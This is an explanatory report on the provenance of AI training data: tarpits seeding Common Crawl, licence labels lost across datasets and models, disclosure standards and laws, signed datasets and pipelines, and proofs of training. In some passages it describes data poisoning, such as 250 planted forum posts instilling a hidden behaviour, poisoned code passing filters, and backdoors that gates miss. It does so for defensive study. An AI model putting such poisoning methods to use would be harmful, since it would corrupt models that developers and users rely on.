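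The researchers collected web addresses that people on Reddit had associated with these tools, and kept eight that members had disclosed as serving generated content. They searched for these addresses in Common Crawl and checked the archived pages, since an address in the index doesn't prove that the tool's output was stored. In the crawls from January to June 2026, they found 564 different documents from three of the addresses. They then searched for older Nepenthes pages in FineWeb, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl, and found one in two monthly portions with more than 443 million documents. The page contains phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5 percent confidence. Its timestamp matches the Common Crawl record to the second.

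One page in 443 million is harmless in itself, and all three addresses belonged to the tools' own developers, so the study doesn't show how much such text ordinary websites contribute. The researchers also didn't train a model on it. The result for Poison Fountain's code is more worrying. Human reviewers found errors in 66.5 percent of a sample, yet 93.6 percent of the code passed the filters used for the StarCoder2 dataset, almost the same as for genuine code from GitHub (95.0 percent). The code passes because it is well formed, which is what the filters check. However, the researchers took it directly from the tool, and it would have to be uploaded to a public repository to reach that dataset.

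Zhang and colleagues first tried to trace Poison Fountain's output by searching for its distinctive errors. This failed because the tool generates a new document for every request, and each error their reviewers had confirmed appeared only once in 2,000 documents. The crawl record, which includes the address, time and hash, did work. Once somebody identifies a tarpit, a developer who has kept those details can delete everything from its address, however normal the text looks.

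In December 2023, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. The dataset's hashes from early 2023 matched those images as accurately as any others. LAION withdrew the dataset, compared the hashes with lists from child protection organisations, and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. It called this number an upper limit for the known material because many of the links were probably dead. Anyone who had built a dataset from LAION-5B and kept the links could compare them with the corrected version, released in August 2024, and delete any that it no longer contained.

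## Datasets that lost their licences and sources when repackaged

Most developers don't build every dataset from their own crawl. They also download collections that others have compiled from existing datasets, often through Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload datasets and models. The upload page has a field for the licence, the terms on which a rights holder lets others use a work. The uploader can fill in this field or leave it blank, and a mistake there can spread to everything built on the dataset.

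### From a Wikipedia article to an "MIT" dataset

Suppose a volunteer writes a Wikipedia article about a lighthouse. Its licence, CC BY-SA, lets anyone copy and adapt the text, even for profit, if they credit the authors and release adaptations under the same terms (share-alike). A university group copies 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, including one about the lighthouse, and writes a question about each. The group publishes the dataset on GitHub and states in its paper that the data is CC BY-SA. It also adds an MIT licence file, which covers only the program that prepared the data. MIT is a permissive software licence that requires little more than keeping the copyright notice and licence text in copies.

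A second team merges this dataset with 300 others into a collection for fine-tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The team cites the group's paper but not Wikipedia. Someone then uploads the collection to Hugging Face, sees the MIT file and enters "MIT" as the licence. A developer trains a model on the collection and releases the model under Apache-2.0, another permissive licence. Nobody meant to deceive anyone, but the record no longer includes the lighthouse paragraph's authors or its share-alike condition, even though the text is unchanged and would still match its original hash.

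Books3, the set of pirated books in the Pile, circulated under an MIT licence although the rights holders of its 196,640 books had not granted the rights that licence gives (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Trust the Label*). A Danish rights group forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023.

### The Data Provenance Initiative's audit

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study by legal and machine learning experts, measured how common such errors are in 44 widely used fine-tuning collections containing 1,858 text datasets. For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence listed on GitHub, Hugging Face, the research index Papers with Code and in the dataset's paper. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had applied to the data rather than the code. They sorted the results by whether the terms allowed commercial use, and used the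 strictest licence when a dataset had several.

The three sites listed no licence for 69 to 72 percent of the datasets. The annotators found most of the missing licences, which left about 31 percent of the datasets without one. On Hugging Face, for example, they found licences for 894 of the 1,289 datasets that had none listed.

The audit rated the label as too permissive for 29 percent of the datasets on GitHub, 27 percent on Hugging Face and 16 percent on Papers with Code. These figures include restricted datasets that had no label at all. A false permission is more dangerous than a missing label, which might prompt a careful developer to investigate. The annotators found 432 datasets whose terms ruled out commercial use. Hugging Face listed 122 of these as commercially usable and 217 with no licence. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistook a licence for the code for a licence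 for the data, as the uploader did with the lighthouse collection.

The audit may overstate the errors because it counted OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using the company's outputs to develop competing models, as a non-commercial licence. Those terms made up 12.3 percent of the licences found, and they may not bind a developer who got the outputs from someone else. But the annotators accepted the licences that dataset authors reported, so they could not catch authors who had licensed other people's text as their own.

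Sources were also hard to recover. Volunteers had to go through about 500 papers by hand to find where the datasets' text originally came from.

### Licences lost between datasets, models and applications

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) at Queen's University in Canada have since traced licences further, from datasets to models to applications. They collected licence data for 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models, then searched GitHub for applications that load the popular ones. Only 3.9 percent of share-alike datasets led to a model with a share-alike licence. In 35.5 percent of the links from a model to an application, permissive terms replaced restrictive ones.

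The group's July 2026 study traced 232,270 complete chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3 percent of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Of the chains that began with an unlicensed dataset, 88.8 percent went on to a model with a definite licence. Among chains with a licence at every stage, permissive terms survived from dataset to application 95.1 percent of the time, while share-alike terms survived 4.7 percent of the time. Hugging Face's Wikipedia dataset has two kinds of licence that require adaptations to stay under the same terms. It began 4,849 chains, and both kinds of licence survived to the application in 86 of them.

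A developer may overlook the licences of a model's training data. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 1,656 of the applications in the study use, is labelled Apache-2.0. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three have share-alike licences.

These studies count changes of label, which are not always breaches of a licence. Courts have not settled whether a model is an adaptation of the texts it was trained on, and if it is not, the share-alike condition may not apply to it. An application's MIT licence may also cover only the programmer's own code and leave the model's terms in force, but a user who reads only the final label will not learn about them. The results come from popular models whose developers declared their training data, and developers have done this for only 7.1 percent of the models on Hugging Face.

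The top 10 percent of unlicensed datasets account for 89.5 percent of the cases in which a model acquired a licence that its data lacked. Clearing the rights to a few of these datasets would therefore help many developers, but it would be difficult. One of them, ImageNet-1K, contains more than a million photographs, and its maintainers cannot license pictures that belong to other people.

Even a correct label may not be enough, because permissive licences require the licence text and copyright notice to accompany each copy. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5 percent of permissively labelled datasets lacked the full text. Only 2.3 percent had both the text and a notice, compared with 74.2 percent of the applications on GitHub. The gap probably reflects habit more than any special difficulty with data, since programmers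 have had decades to get used to including a licence file and have tools that check for one.

### The case for a common standard

*Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing tools each solve part of this problem and do not work together. Content Credentials can authenticate a single file, but do not describe how thousands of files became a dataset. A website's robots.txt file tells crawlers which pages to avoid, but it records only a yes-or-no choice by the site's operator, and crawlers can ignore it. Documentation standards allow much more detail, but people have to write the documentation, and often don't.

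Public data collections trade off coverage, detail and accuracy. Common Crawl is large and accurate but records little about each page. Hugging Face covers a vast number of datasets, but their descriptions are uneven and often incorrect. The Data Provenance Initiative's records are detailed and accurate, but compiling them takes expert labour, so they cover far fewer datasets.

Longpre and colleagues therefore want one framework that covers every type of data and that software can search and extend. Users should be able to verify its entries or at least judge their reliability. It should also link each dataset to its sources, so that software can work out a collection's terms from those of its sources. Such software would have found one share-alike dataset among the 301 in the lighthouse collection and warned the uploader against choosing the "MIT" licence.

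They acknowledge that a burdensome standard could favour large companies, and that an incomplete one could create false confidence. They also point out that developers have a reason to say little about their datasets, because disclosure can lead to lawsuits, and suggest legal protection for those who disclose. The risk of lawsuits may matter more than the lack of a standard, since Hugging Face already lets developers list a model's training datasets in a structured field, and more than nine in ten leave it empty.

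SPDX and CycloneDX, two formats for listing software components, can now also describe datasets and models and the links between them. But according to the Queen's University group, as of July 2026 no tool filled in these lists automatically or tracked licences from Hugging Face to GitHub.

*Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) presents an AI agent from the South Korean company LG that searches the web for a dataset's licence and sources, then for the sources of those sources, until it has a full family tree. It scores every dataset in the tree on 14 legal criteria, from 1 (highest risk) to 5 (lowest). The overall rating is a sum, weighted by importance, of the lowest score in the tree for each criterion. A dataset whose own licence scores 5 on a criterion therefore drops to 1 on that criterion if any ancestor scores 1.

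UltraFeedback, a fine-tuning dataset labelled with an MIT licence, looks safe for commercial use when judged alone, but it is classed as high-risk once the sources it was built from are included, because it depends on Common Crawl and OpenAI's GPT-4. Of 2,852 datasets that seemed commercially usable by their own terms, only 605 still did after their sources were traced.

That drop partly reflects the scoring rule, under which a single risky ancestor can decide the result however little it contributed. It also depends on treating scraped web text as a serious legal risk, which is disputed while courts are still deciding when training is fair use. The tracing is more persuasive than the legal verdict. In one test, the agent missed fewer than 19 percent of the sources, while human experts missed more than 35 percent. Sohn (2025) reports that the agent takes 53 seconds per dataset and a person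 takes 40 minutes. LG publishes the results in an open database and has lawyers check them, but LG AI Research's *About NEXUS* does not guarantee their accuracy.

### A corpus built from openly licensed text

Tracing can expose a bad licence label after the fact. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tried to keep such labels out from the start when they built the eight-terabyte corpus described in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They drew on 30 sources and accepted only text in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. They used a source only if they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence.

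This ruled out OpenAlex, a research-paper index with unreliable licence information, and a copy of the discussion site Hacker News, whose comments have no open licence. It also ruled out YouTube Commons, a ready-made set of video transcripts, because anyone can upload a stranger's video to YouTube and mark it as openly licensed. The builders instead hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that publish their own material and transcribed 1.1 million of their videos.

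They searched 52 Common Crawl releases for web pages with Creative Commons markers. Such a marker can apply to a single borrowed photograph and not to the page's text, so they checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything. They also left out text written by language models, because it is unclear whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

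Kandpal and colleagues admit that their dataset probably contains some falsely licensed text. For example, a public-domain government report may quote a copyrighted book. Authors may also have changed their licences since the team collected the data in late 2024.

*MixtureVitae* (2025) also takes pages from outside its lists of approved websites if they contain words such as "CC-BY-SA" and no phrase such as "all rights reserved". This saves much manual work, but a page with a borrowed photograph and no copyright notice could pass the filter. In *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) combine 36 billion tokens of newly collected Dutch text with material from existing corpora. One of these, Common Corpus, does not keep full licence information for every document. They had to vet the existing material again before releasing the combined corpus under a CC-BY licence.

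The Common Pile's builders tested it by training two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The 1-trillion-token model beat models of the same size and training budget, including Meta's first Llama, whose training data was mostly unlicensed, on more than half of the benchmarks. The 2-trillion-token model was competitive with Llama 2. Both were strong on academic knowledge and code. The 1-trillion-token model was weaker on everyday common sense, perhaps because the corpus has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport, which people rarely publish under open licences.

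The comparison models date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. The Common Pile could not have supplied that much text, and even the 2-trillion-token run repeated some sources up to 16 times. Developers can therefore train a useful small model on carefully licensed text, but nobody has shown that enough openly licensed text exists to train one at the current frontier. Later developers can reuse the Common Pile's licence checks. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) presents TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained entirely on the Common Pile.

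### Unsigned documentation and disclosure laws

Developers who do not build such a corpus can still document the one they have. Two voluntary standards are for describing individual datasets, and two laws require developers to summarise all the data used to train a model or system.

| | Who fills it in | What it describes | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croissant | Dataset publisher or hub | One dataset's licence, files and structure | Voluntary |
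| Data & Trust Alliance standard | Dataset supplier | One dataset's source, lineage and permitted use | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it |
| EU summary of training content | Developer of a general-purpose model | Main datasets and most-scraped web domains | Law, since August 2025 for new models |
| California's AB 2013 | Developer of a generative AI system | Twelve topics, in general terms | Law, since January 2026 |

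The main strength of Croissant, a standard from the industry group MLCommons, is that software can read it. Hugging Face generates Croissant files automatically from the information on a dataset's page, which makes them common but also copies any wrong licence into the new file. Nineteen corporations, including IBM and Walmart, developed the Data & Trust Alliance standard, which Longpre and colleagues say offers a way to trace lineage. It suits companies that buy data from each other and can insist on a completed form. Neither standard requires a signature, so anyone who later copies the data can change an entry without leaving a trace.

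The EU's template asks developers to name large public datasets and to list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, by volume. Smaller companies may list fewer. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The list can show a publisher whether a developer scraped its site heavily, but not which articles the developer took or on what terms.

California's law asks for less precise information. Developers must describe the sources or owners of their datasets, but they don't have to list individual works. They must also disclose whether they licensed the datasets, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether they used synthetic data. OpenAI's statement refers to broad groups such as public material and data from partners, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).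 The Wikipedia volunteer could not use that statement to find out what happened to the lighthouse article.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is challenging even this much disclosure in court. It argues that the law unconstitutionally compels speech and could expose trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law for the company. In the part of the ruling reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judge treats the summaries as information that helps people choose between models. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the duty to disclose still applies. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) sets out the argument against xAI's position, that without such laws a few companies control what the public can learn about these systems. Both arguments have some force, but summaries this general seem unlikely to reveal much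 to a competitor.

### What a signature on a wrong label is worth

If the person who uploaded the lighthouse collection had signed a dataset record covering the files' hashes and the licence entry "MIT", every later copy would carry the wrong licence under a valid signature. The uploader could sign a corrected record, but people who had already downloaded the old one would have no reason to look for a replacement.

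If an uploader signed a collection as MIT-licensed, developers could ask where that licence came from, and recheck the uploader's other datasets if the answer was poor. The signed record would be more useful if it also listed the collection's source datasets by hash. If a university group had signed one of those datasets as CC BY-SA, software could compare the two records and report the conflict without anyone having to judge the uploader's honesty. The check would miss any dataset the uploader left off the list.

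Knowing the uploader's name is less useful for obtaining a legal remedy. The MIT licence provides material "as is" and disclaims any warranty, including one against infringement, so the signer has promised nothing about the rights. A developer who relied on the label may still be liable to the copyright owner, because US law does not require intent, though good faith can reduce the damages. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the developer's liability depended on how it had obtained and kept its books, and a dataset label could not have changed that.

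Authors may struggle to hold anyone responsible for a missing record. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California recently dismissed an artist's claim that Meta had removed copyright information from art used for AI training, but allowed the artist to amend the claim.

A signed licence label is most useful when the signer has also guaranteed the rights in a contract and could afford to pay if the guarantee proved false. A publisher that sells its archive can offer this protection, but someone with a free Hugging Face account usually can't, so a developer who wants to rely on that person's label still has to find the original source and read its terms.

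## Signing a training set and the steps that produced it

A developer that has traced its sources and read their terms can at least make later changes to the data detectable. It can sign the dataset, sign a record of each processing step, and name the dataset in a signed record of the finished model. C2PA has published instructions for doing much of this with Content Credentials, which it designed for pictures and video.

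### A credential for a dataset

The simplest case in C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* is a dataset in a single file. The publisher hashes the file and signs a manifest containing the hash, much as a camera does for a photograph. For a dataset with many files, the manifest gives the address of the folder and lists the location and hash of each file. A replaced file no longer matches its hash in the signed list. An added file has no entry, and the developer's software should refuse to load it.

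Most training data comes in text or binary formats with no room for a manifest. C2PA therefore suggests a sidecar, a separate file that holds the manifest and points to the data. C2PA's newer method for plain text would insert invisible characters into the training data. A sidecar avoids this, but people who copy the data can easily leave the sidecar behind.

Developers usually train a model on most of a dataset and keep smaller parts to measure how well it handles material it has not seen. In the guidance's example, a demonstration by the company Metaphysic, a top-level manifest lists separate manifests for the training, test and evaluation parts. If someone moved test questions into the training part, the model would score better without having improved, but the move would be visible in the signed lists. C2PA also suggests analysing the parts statistically to show that the developer did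 not choose an easy test. An outsider would need access to the data to do that, because they could learn nothing about its content from the hashes.

The guidance calls the list simple and efficient, which is true for thousands of files, but it also mentions language-model datasets with trillions of items. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of a trillion items would fill 32 terabytes, four times the size of the Common Pile. To check one item against the signature, a recipient would need the whole list, whereas a Merkle tree would require about 40 hashes. A developer can shorten the list by hashing large files that each hold thousands of documents, but a recipient then can't use the list to check whether a particular document is in the set.

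The finished model has its own manifest, which lists the training dataset as an ingredient, by location and hash, alongside the files that hold the model's structure and parameters. The guidance's example, a model that outlines brain tumours, gives the same hash for three different files, so it is a template and not the record of a real model. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. Developers can also sign checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, and each signed checkpoint identifies the one before it. The ingredient list is still the developer's own statement, and proving that the training run used the listed data requires other methods.

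### The 2021 proposal behind it

C2PA's guidance builds on work at Microsoft Research. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) adapted a system for authenticating news media to datasets, software and models, and named the result VAMP. Other researchers were training programs to recognise poisoned data, but these miss some attacks and raise false alarms. Comparing hashes avoids both errors, provided that someone hashed the right data to begin with.

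VAMP already had many of the features in C2PA's guidance. Stokes and colleagues put the manifest for training.csv in a neighbouring file, training.csv.man, because inserting it into the dataset could break existing training programs. A "transformation manifest" points to the manifests of whatever an object was made from, so a decompressed dataset points to the compressed one and a fine-tuned model points to its base model. For splits, they used a "facsimile" link, which records only that the publisher considers two datasets similar or related. This is weaker evidence because it doesn't show which documents went into which split.

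They also considered checking data during training, using a separate hash for each small batch that the program reads. But developers often choose the batch size by experiment, so the publisher would have to supply hashes for every size they might try.

### Two sources and one model

For example, a developer might receive 60,000 individually signed articles from a news agency and crawl 40,000 posts from a forum. Nobody has signed the posts, so the developer signs the crawl. Deduplication removes 8,000 documents and a quality filter removes another 12,000, leaving 80,000. The developer sets aside 2,000 for testing and 2,000 for evaluation, and trains a model on the other 76,000.

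After each step, the developer signs a record containing the Merkle roots of the input and output, a hash of the program and the settings used. The output root in the deduplication record must equal the input root in the filtering record, and so on down to the model. In the design from *Poisoned Acoustics*, each stage signs its output before the next stage reads it, and the training program checks the root before loading any data and stops if it doesn't match. If an employee edits one post after filtering, the program that splits the data will compute a different root and halt.

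An auditor can start from the model and follow the records back to the agency's signatures and the developer's signature on the crawl. But the roots link whole sets, so they don't show what happened to an individual article.

### What processing does to the signature on an article

Deduplication can discard the signed copy. If a forum post reproduces an article exactly, both have the same hash and the agency's signature is valid for either one. But if the post lacks the last paragraph, the signature is valid only for the article, and a program that keeps whichever copy it reads first may keep the post. The developer can set the program to prefer signed copies, and should also record which documents the program treated as duplicates. Otherwise, if the agency later withdraws the article, a search for its hash will find nothing even though most of its text is still in the corpus.

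A filter that removes whole documents changes the training set's root but leaves the signatures on the remaining documents valid. A filter that deletes lines within documents, such as a repeated copyright notice, also invalidates the signature on every document it changes.

Training programs then shuffle the documents, which mixes the sources. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) handles this with a lattice hash, which turns each item into a row of numbers and adds the rows together, so the total is the same in any order. The software keeps a running total for each source and, after a full pass through the data, compares it with the total that the source signed. It checked datasets up to 180 times as fast on a graphics processor as on a conventional one, though the test datasets were small. Because the comparison comes at the end of the pass, a model may already have learned from altered data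 by the time the software detects it.

The same arithmetic could record a filtering step. Subtracting the rows for the removed documents from the signed total should give the total for the remaining documents. But the recipient would need the removed documents themselves, because a dishonest developer who supplied only their rows could choose numbers that gave the right result.

Tokenisation turns the text of every document into numbers, and the software packs the numbers from many documents end to end into large binary files. According to *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026), common tools keep the boundaries between documents but drop the information about authors and sources. Xue's system writes an index during this step that lists each document's source and number of tokens, in order. The index needs no entries for individual tokens because the counts are enough to locate each document. If the first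 three documents have 700, 1,200 and 300 tokens, the third occupies positions 1,901 to 2,200.

Xue tested the system on up to 219,555 pages of Chinese Wikipedia. It slowed processing by 1.3 to 4.0 percent in one common software framework and by 2.1 to 19.0 percent in another, where storage also grew by 23 to 33 percent. On Linux kernel source code, whose files are quick to process, the second framework lost up to 41 percent of its speed. The overhead depends heavily on the software and the data, but it is small compared with the resources needed to train a large model.

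The developer can preserve the link to the agency's signature through tokenisation by signing a record that lists each article's original hash and the positions of its tokens. OriginBlame produces most of this record, but it stores its records as ordinary text files, which the developer would have to sign before outsiders could rely on them. It also has to run while the data is being processed, and Xue gives no way to add the records to an existing dataset.

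Edits also make records harder to trace. When Xue changed 10 percent of the texts, deleted 5 percent and added 5 percent new ones, exact hashes reconnected 85 to 87 percent of the records. Using a language model to compare meaning raised this to 96 to 98 percent. Those extra links are informed guesses, like matches found by fingerprint, and a signed record should mark them as such.

A recipient has to trust whoever signed the record of a step, unless someone can repeat it. Filtering and tokenisation usually treat each document separately, so an auditor who has the input, the program and the settings can rerun them on a sample. If the developer falsified 1 percent of the results, a random sample of 300 would include at least one false result about 95 percent of the time. A sample of that size would almost certainly miss 250 planted documents in a corpus of a billion. Deduplication compares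 documents with each other, so the auditor would have to rerun it on the whole set.

### Records made while the program runs

Developers who write such records by hand will forget steps, and some will lie. Several newer systems produce the records automatically.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), from researchers at the chip maker Intel, runs each step in a trusted execution environment, the protected area of a processor that some researchers also propose for data spaces. If the developer filtered its 92,000 documents this way, an Atlas program would hash the input and output, record how the filter ran, and sign the record with a key generated inside the protected area. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, which links the steps into a chain. Atlas uses C2PA's manifest format and writes the records to a log that only allows additions, so nobody can replace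 an old record unnoticed.

The hardware makes it much harder for a cloud provider or the developer to falsify a step that runs inside it. Spoczynski and colleagues seem too optimistic in expecting the log to also expose ingredients that a developer did not declare. If the developer secretly adds 5,000 documents to the forum crawl before handing it to Atlas, the system will accurately record the enlarged crawl as the input. The design also only partly covers graphics processors, which developers use for most large-scale training.

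In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), a group led from Ghent University, avoid special hardware by having an independent platform train the model. The customer uploads a dataset, a model and settings, but cannot run any code. The platform hashes everything involved and signs a bill of materials, which lists the components in a format the software industry already uses. The researchers suggest that a consumer protection agency could back such a service.

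This gives customers very little freedom. The prototype handles only classification and regression, on tables and images, with one software framework. Its record also covers only the training step, so it would omit the example's deduplication, filter and split, which would have happened before the platform received the data. The prototype does not yet link one bill of materials to another.

Making the bill of materials took under 0.4 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. The longer runs repeated the same data more often, so there was no more data to hash. A real corpus would take longer. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on a conventional processor. At four bytes per parameter, the model is about 6.4 gigabytes, so hashing the eight terabytes of the Common Pile at the same speed would take around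 nine hours. Dividing the work among many processors would shorten this, but even nine hours is tolerable before a training run that lasts weeks.

Records are useful only if somebody acts on them, so *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, March 2026) proposes a gate that every dataset and model must pass before entering a company's trusted systems. The producer signs claims about the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and training run, and ties them to the hash of the result. The gate checks the claims, scans the files, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the dataset or model. For example, if a team downloads a model that has no signer and uses a file format that can run hidden code, the gate quarantines it and lists what is missing.

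Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the gate. They plan to measure, among other things, how much work the quarantine makes for staff. That workload may determine whether companies can use the gate, because a strict one would hold back most public datasets and models until more producers sign. They also accept that the gate cannot reliably detect a model with a well-hidden backdoor.

| System | Measured cost | Whom the user must trust |
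|---|---|---|
| VAMP, by Stokes and colleagues | None reported | The signing service, the certificate authorities, and every computer and tool involved |
| Atlas, by Spoczynski and colleagues | Training overhead under 8% in preliminary tests | The hardware maker, the log's operator and whoever checks the records |
| AIBoMGen, by Vandendriessche and colleagues | 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per job | The platform's operator, which signs everything with one key |
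| Signed training claims, by Tan and colleagues | Not yet measured | Whoever signs each claim, and the gate's operator |

The low overhead suggests that speed is not the main obstacle for these systems. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of ways to monitor and document AI systems. It reports many designs and prototypes, including several that link datasets and models by hash, but few that anyone had tested over a long period in real use.

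### Who signs today

Companies have made more progress in signing models than in signing datasets. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for signing all of a model's files together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues presented it on behalf of Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (June 2025). NVIDIA uses the format to sign every version of the models it hosts in its own catalogue. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), which sets out maturity levels for the practice, uses NVIDIA as its case study.

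OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes Google's prototype of the format on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. When a user uploads a model, the site obtains a short-lived certificate for the user's account, signs the model, and records the signature in a public log. The user doesn't have to manage a key, which removes one of the main reasons people don't sign. Anyone who downloads the model can then tell whether it came from, say, Meta's account or an impostor's.

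The signature identifies the account and shows that the files haven't changed since the upload, but it isn't evidence of how the model was trained. OpenSSF acknowledges that hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face don't indicate whether an uploaded model matches the one its makers intended to train. The signing tool also accepts self-signed certificates, which don't prove who the signer is.

Signed datasets are harder to find. OpenSSF suggests that sites hosting datasets could adopt the same method. The demonstration in C2PA's guidance consists of three videos. Most developers would first have to record what a signature could cover. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 29.6 percent of the models on Hugging Face name their base model. Some of the others have no base model, but many probably do.

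### Data that was bad before anyone signed it

Suppose that, a week before the crawl, an attacker had posted 250 messages on the forum, written to plant a hidden behaviour in any model trained on them. Every root would match, and the model would still learn the behaviour. Vandendriessche and colleagues concede that their platform would not detect poisoned data in a valid format. Stokes and colleagues claim to counter only one class of data poisoning, in which someone alters a dataset after its publisher has signed it, although their title suggests broader protection.

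Protection starts with the first signature. The agency signed its articles on publication, so changing one on its way to the developer would break its signature. The forum posts are protected only from the crawl onward. None of these systems can detect an earlier change on the website or behind a link.

Defenders of signing reply that data and models can still be tampered with after the crawl. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who sabotaged the company's AI models. They conclude that software should check datasets and models every time it loads them, since a check on arrival would miss later tampering by staff. Requiring the root to match would catch an employee who edited stored data. If the employee altered the filter program instead, its hash would differ from that of the approved version.

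This reply is sound, but an insider who is authorised to run a step can also sign its output. VAMP does not defend against this because it assumes the computers and software tools are secure. Atlas and AIBoMGen deny the developer's staff access to the signing key, which is their main advantage over records that the developer signs itself. A company that uses neither could require a second employee to rerun the step and also sign the output.

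Defenders also argue that records make recall possible. Mihai Maruseac of Google, quoted by OpenSSF, hopes developers will be able to "inspect the ML supply chain immediately in case of incidents". Suppose the news agency discovers that a reporter invented 40 of its articles. The developer looks up their hashes and finds that the filter removed nine. The other 31 are still in the data, three of them as near copies from the forum. Thirty are in the training part and one is in the test part. The index gives the positions of their tokens, and the model manifests show which models used the set. Without these records, the developer might have to discard all 60,000 of the agency's articles or do nothing.

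Xue measured this difference on 10,000 Wikipedia pages. One contributor had worked on 99 of them, so discarding the whole dataset to remove that person's work would have deleted 101 times as many pages as necessary. But a maintenance program called InternetArchiveBot had edited 7,953 of the pages, and removing those would also delete text by thousands of people who had not requested removal. Recall works best for documents with a single author or owner, like the agency's articles.

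A model that has already learned from the documents is harder to correct. Xue tried two methods of making a 1.7-billion-parameter model forget one contributor's pages. With the method that had more effect, by one of two measures, choosing the pages from the provenance records damaged the model's other knowledge less than choosing the same number at random. When given part of the text, the model could still reconstruct 50 to 88 percent of the answers it was supposed to forget. Xue ran each test only once, and stronger settings might work better.

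Retraining from a checkpoint saved before the model saw the invented articles is more reliable, and signed checkpoint records would help the developer find one. But this may not save much work compared with retraining from scratch. If the 30 articles are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the first will appear on average about 3 percent of the way through the run, and the developer will have to repeat the rest. If the agency's articles had been used only in a separate fine-tuning stage, the developer could return to the base model and repeat just that stage.

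## Proving that a model was trained on the declared data

The training data listed in a model's signed record is only what the developer claims to have used. A developer could sign one dataset, train on another and list the first, and the signatures on the dataset and the model's record would both verify.

A developer who declares a training set claims to have used that data, followed the declared procedure, and used no other data. The last claim matters most to an author whose work may be in the model, and it is the hardest to prove. An auditor can test whether a model has learned from a declared document by running the model on it, but cannot do this for an undisclosed document. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer who trains first on a privately scraped dataset and then on an approved one. The developer could report the second stage honestly and still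 conceal the first. Even 250 undisclosed documents may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour. To rule out hidden data, an auditor has to account for every step from the model's random starting values to its release.

Most developers declare too little for anyone to check. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored 41 language model releases against 24 disclosure requirements for pretraining, and the median release met six. Releases that published little beyond the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) met about five on average, while those that also made the training process public met about 16.

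### How a zero-knowledge proof of training works

A zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond the truth of a statement, can also show that a certain program, run on a certain dataset, produced a certain model. The developer can keep the data and the model secret but must first commit to them. A commitment is a short value, much like a hash, that binds the developer to the data without disclosing it. The developer mixes in a secret random number so that an outsider can't guess a document, hash it and check for a match.

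Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Training consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers. If tables A and B each have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, multiplying them in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. A checker who receives the claimed result C can pick a column r of 1,000 random numbers and test whether A(Br) equals Cr. That takes three million multiplications, and a wrong C almost always fails. Zero-knowledge systems apply related tests to numbers the prover has cryptographically committed to, so the checker never sees the tables.

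The developer does much more of the work. For each training step, the proof has to cover the model's predictions, the calculation of how each weight should change to reduce the error, and the change itself. Proof systems also work with whole numbers, so the developer has to round the model's fractions to a fixed precision and replace functions such as exponentials with table lookups.

### A fine-tuning run with a proof for every step

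*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, from October 2025, reduces this work by using LoRA, which freezes the model's original tables and trains a small correction to each one. Fully training a table with 4,096 rows and columns would change 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 correction is the product of two narrow tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers.

Before training, the developer publishes the Merkle root of the dataset, a hash of the starting model, and a hash of a policy file that lists the permitted licences, training settings and any quotas. At each step, the developer proves that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the correction changed as the declared settings require, within a small tolerance for rounding. A public seed can determine the batches, so that the checker can work out which examples belong in each. The developer can instead keep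 the selection secret and prove only that the examples are in the dataset, which takes about 6 percent longer.

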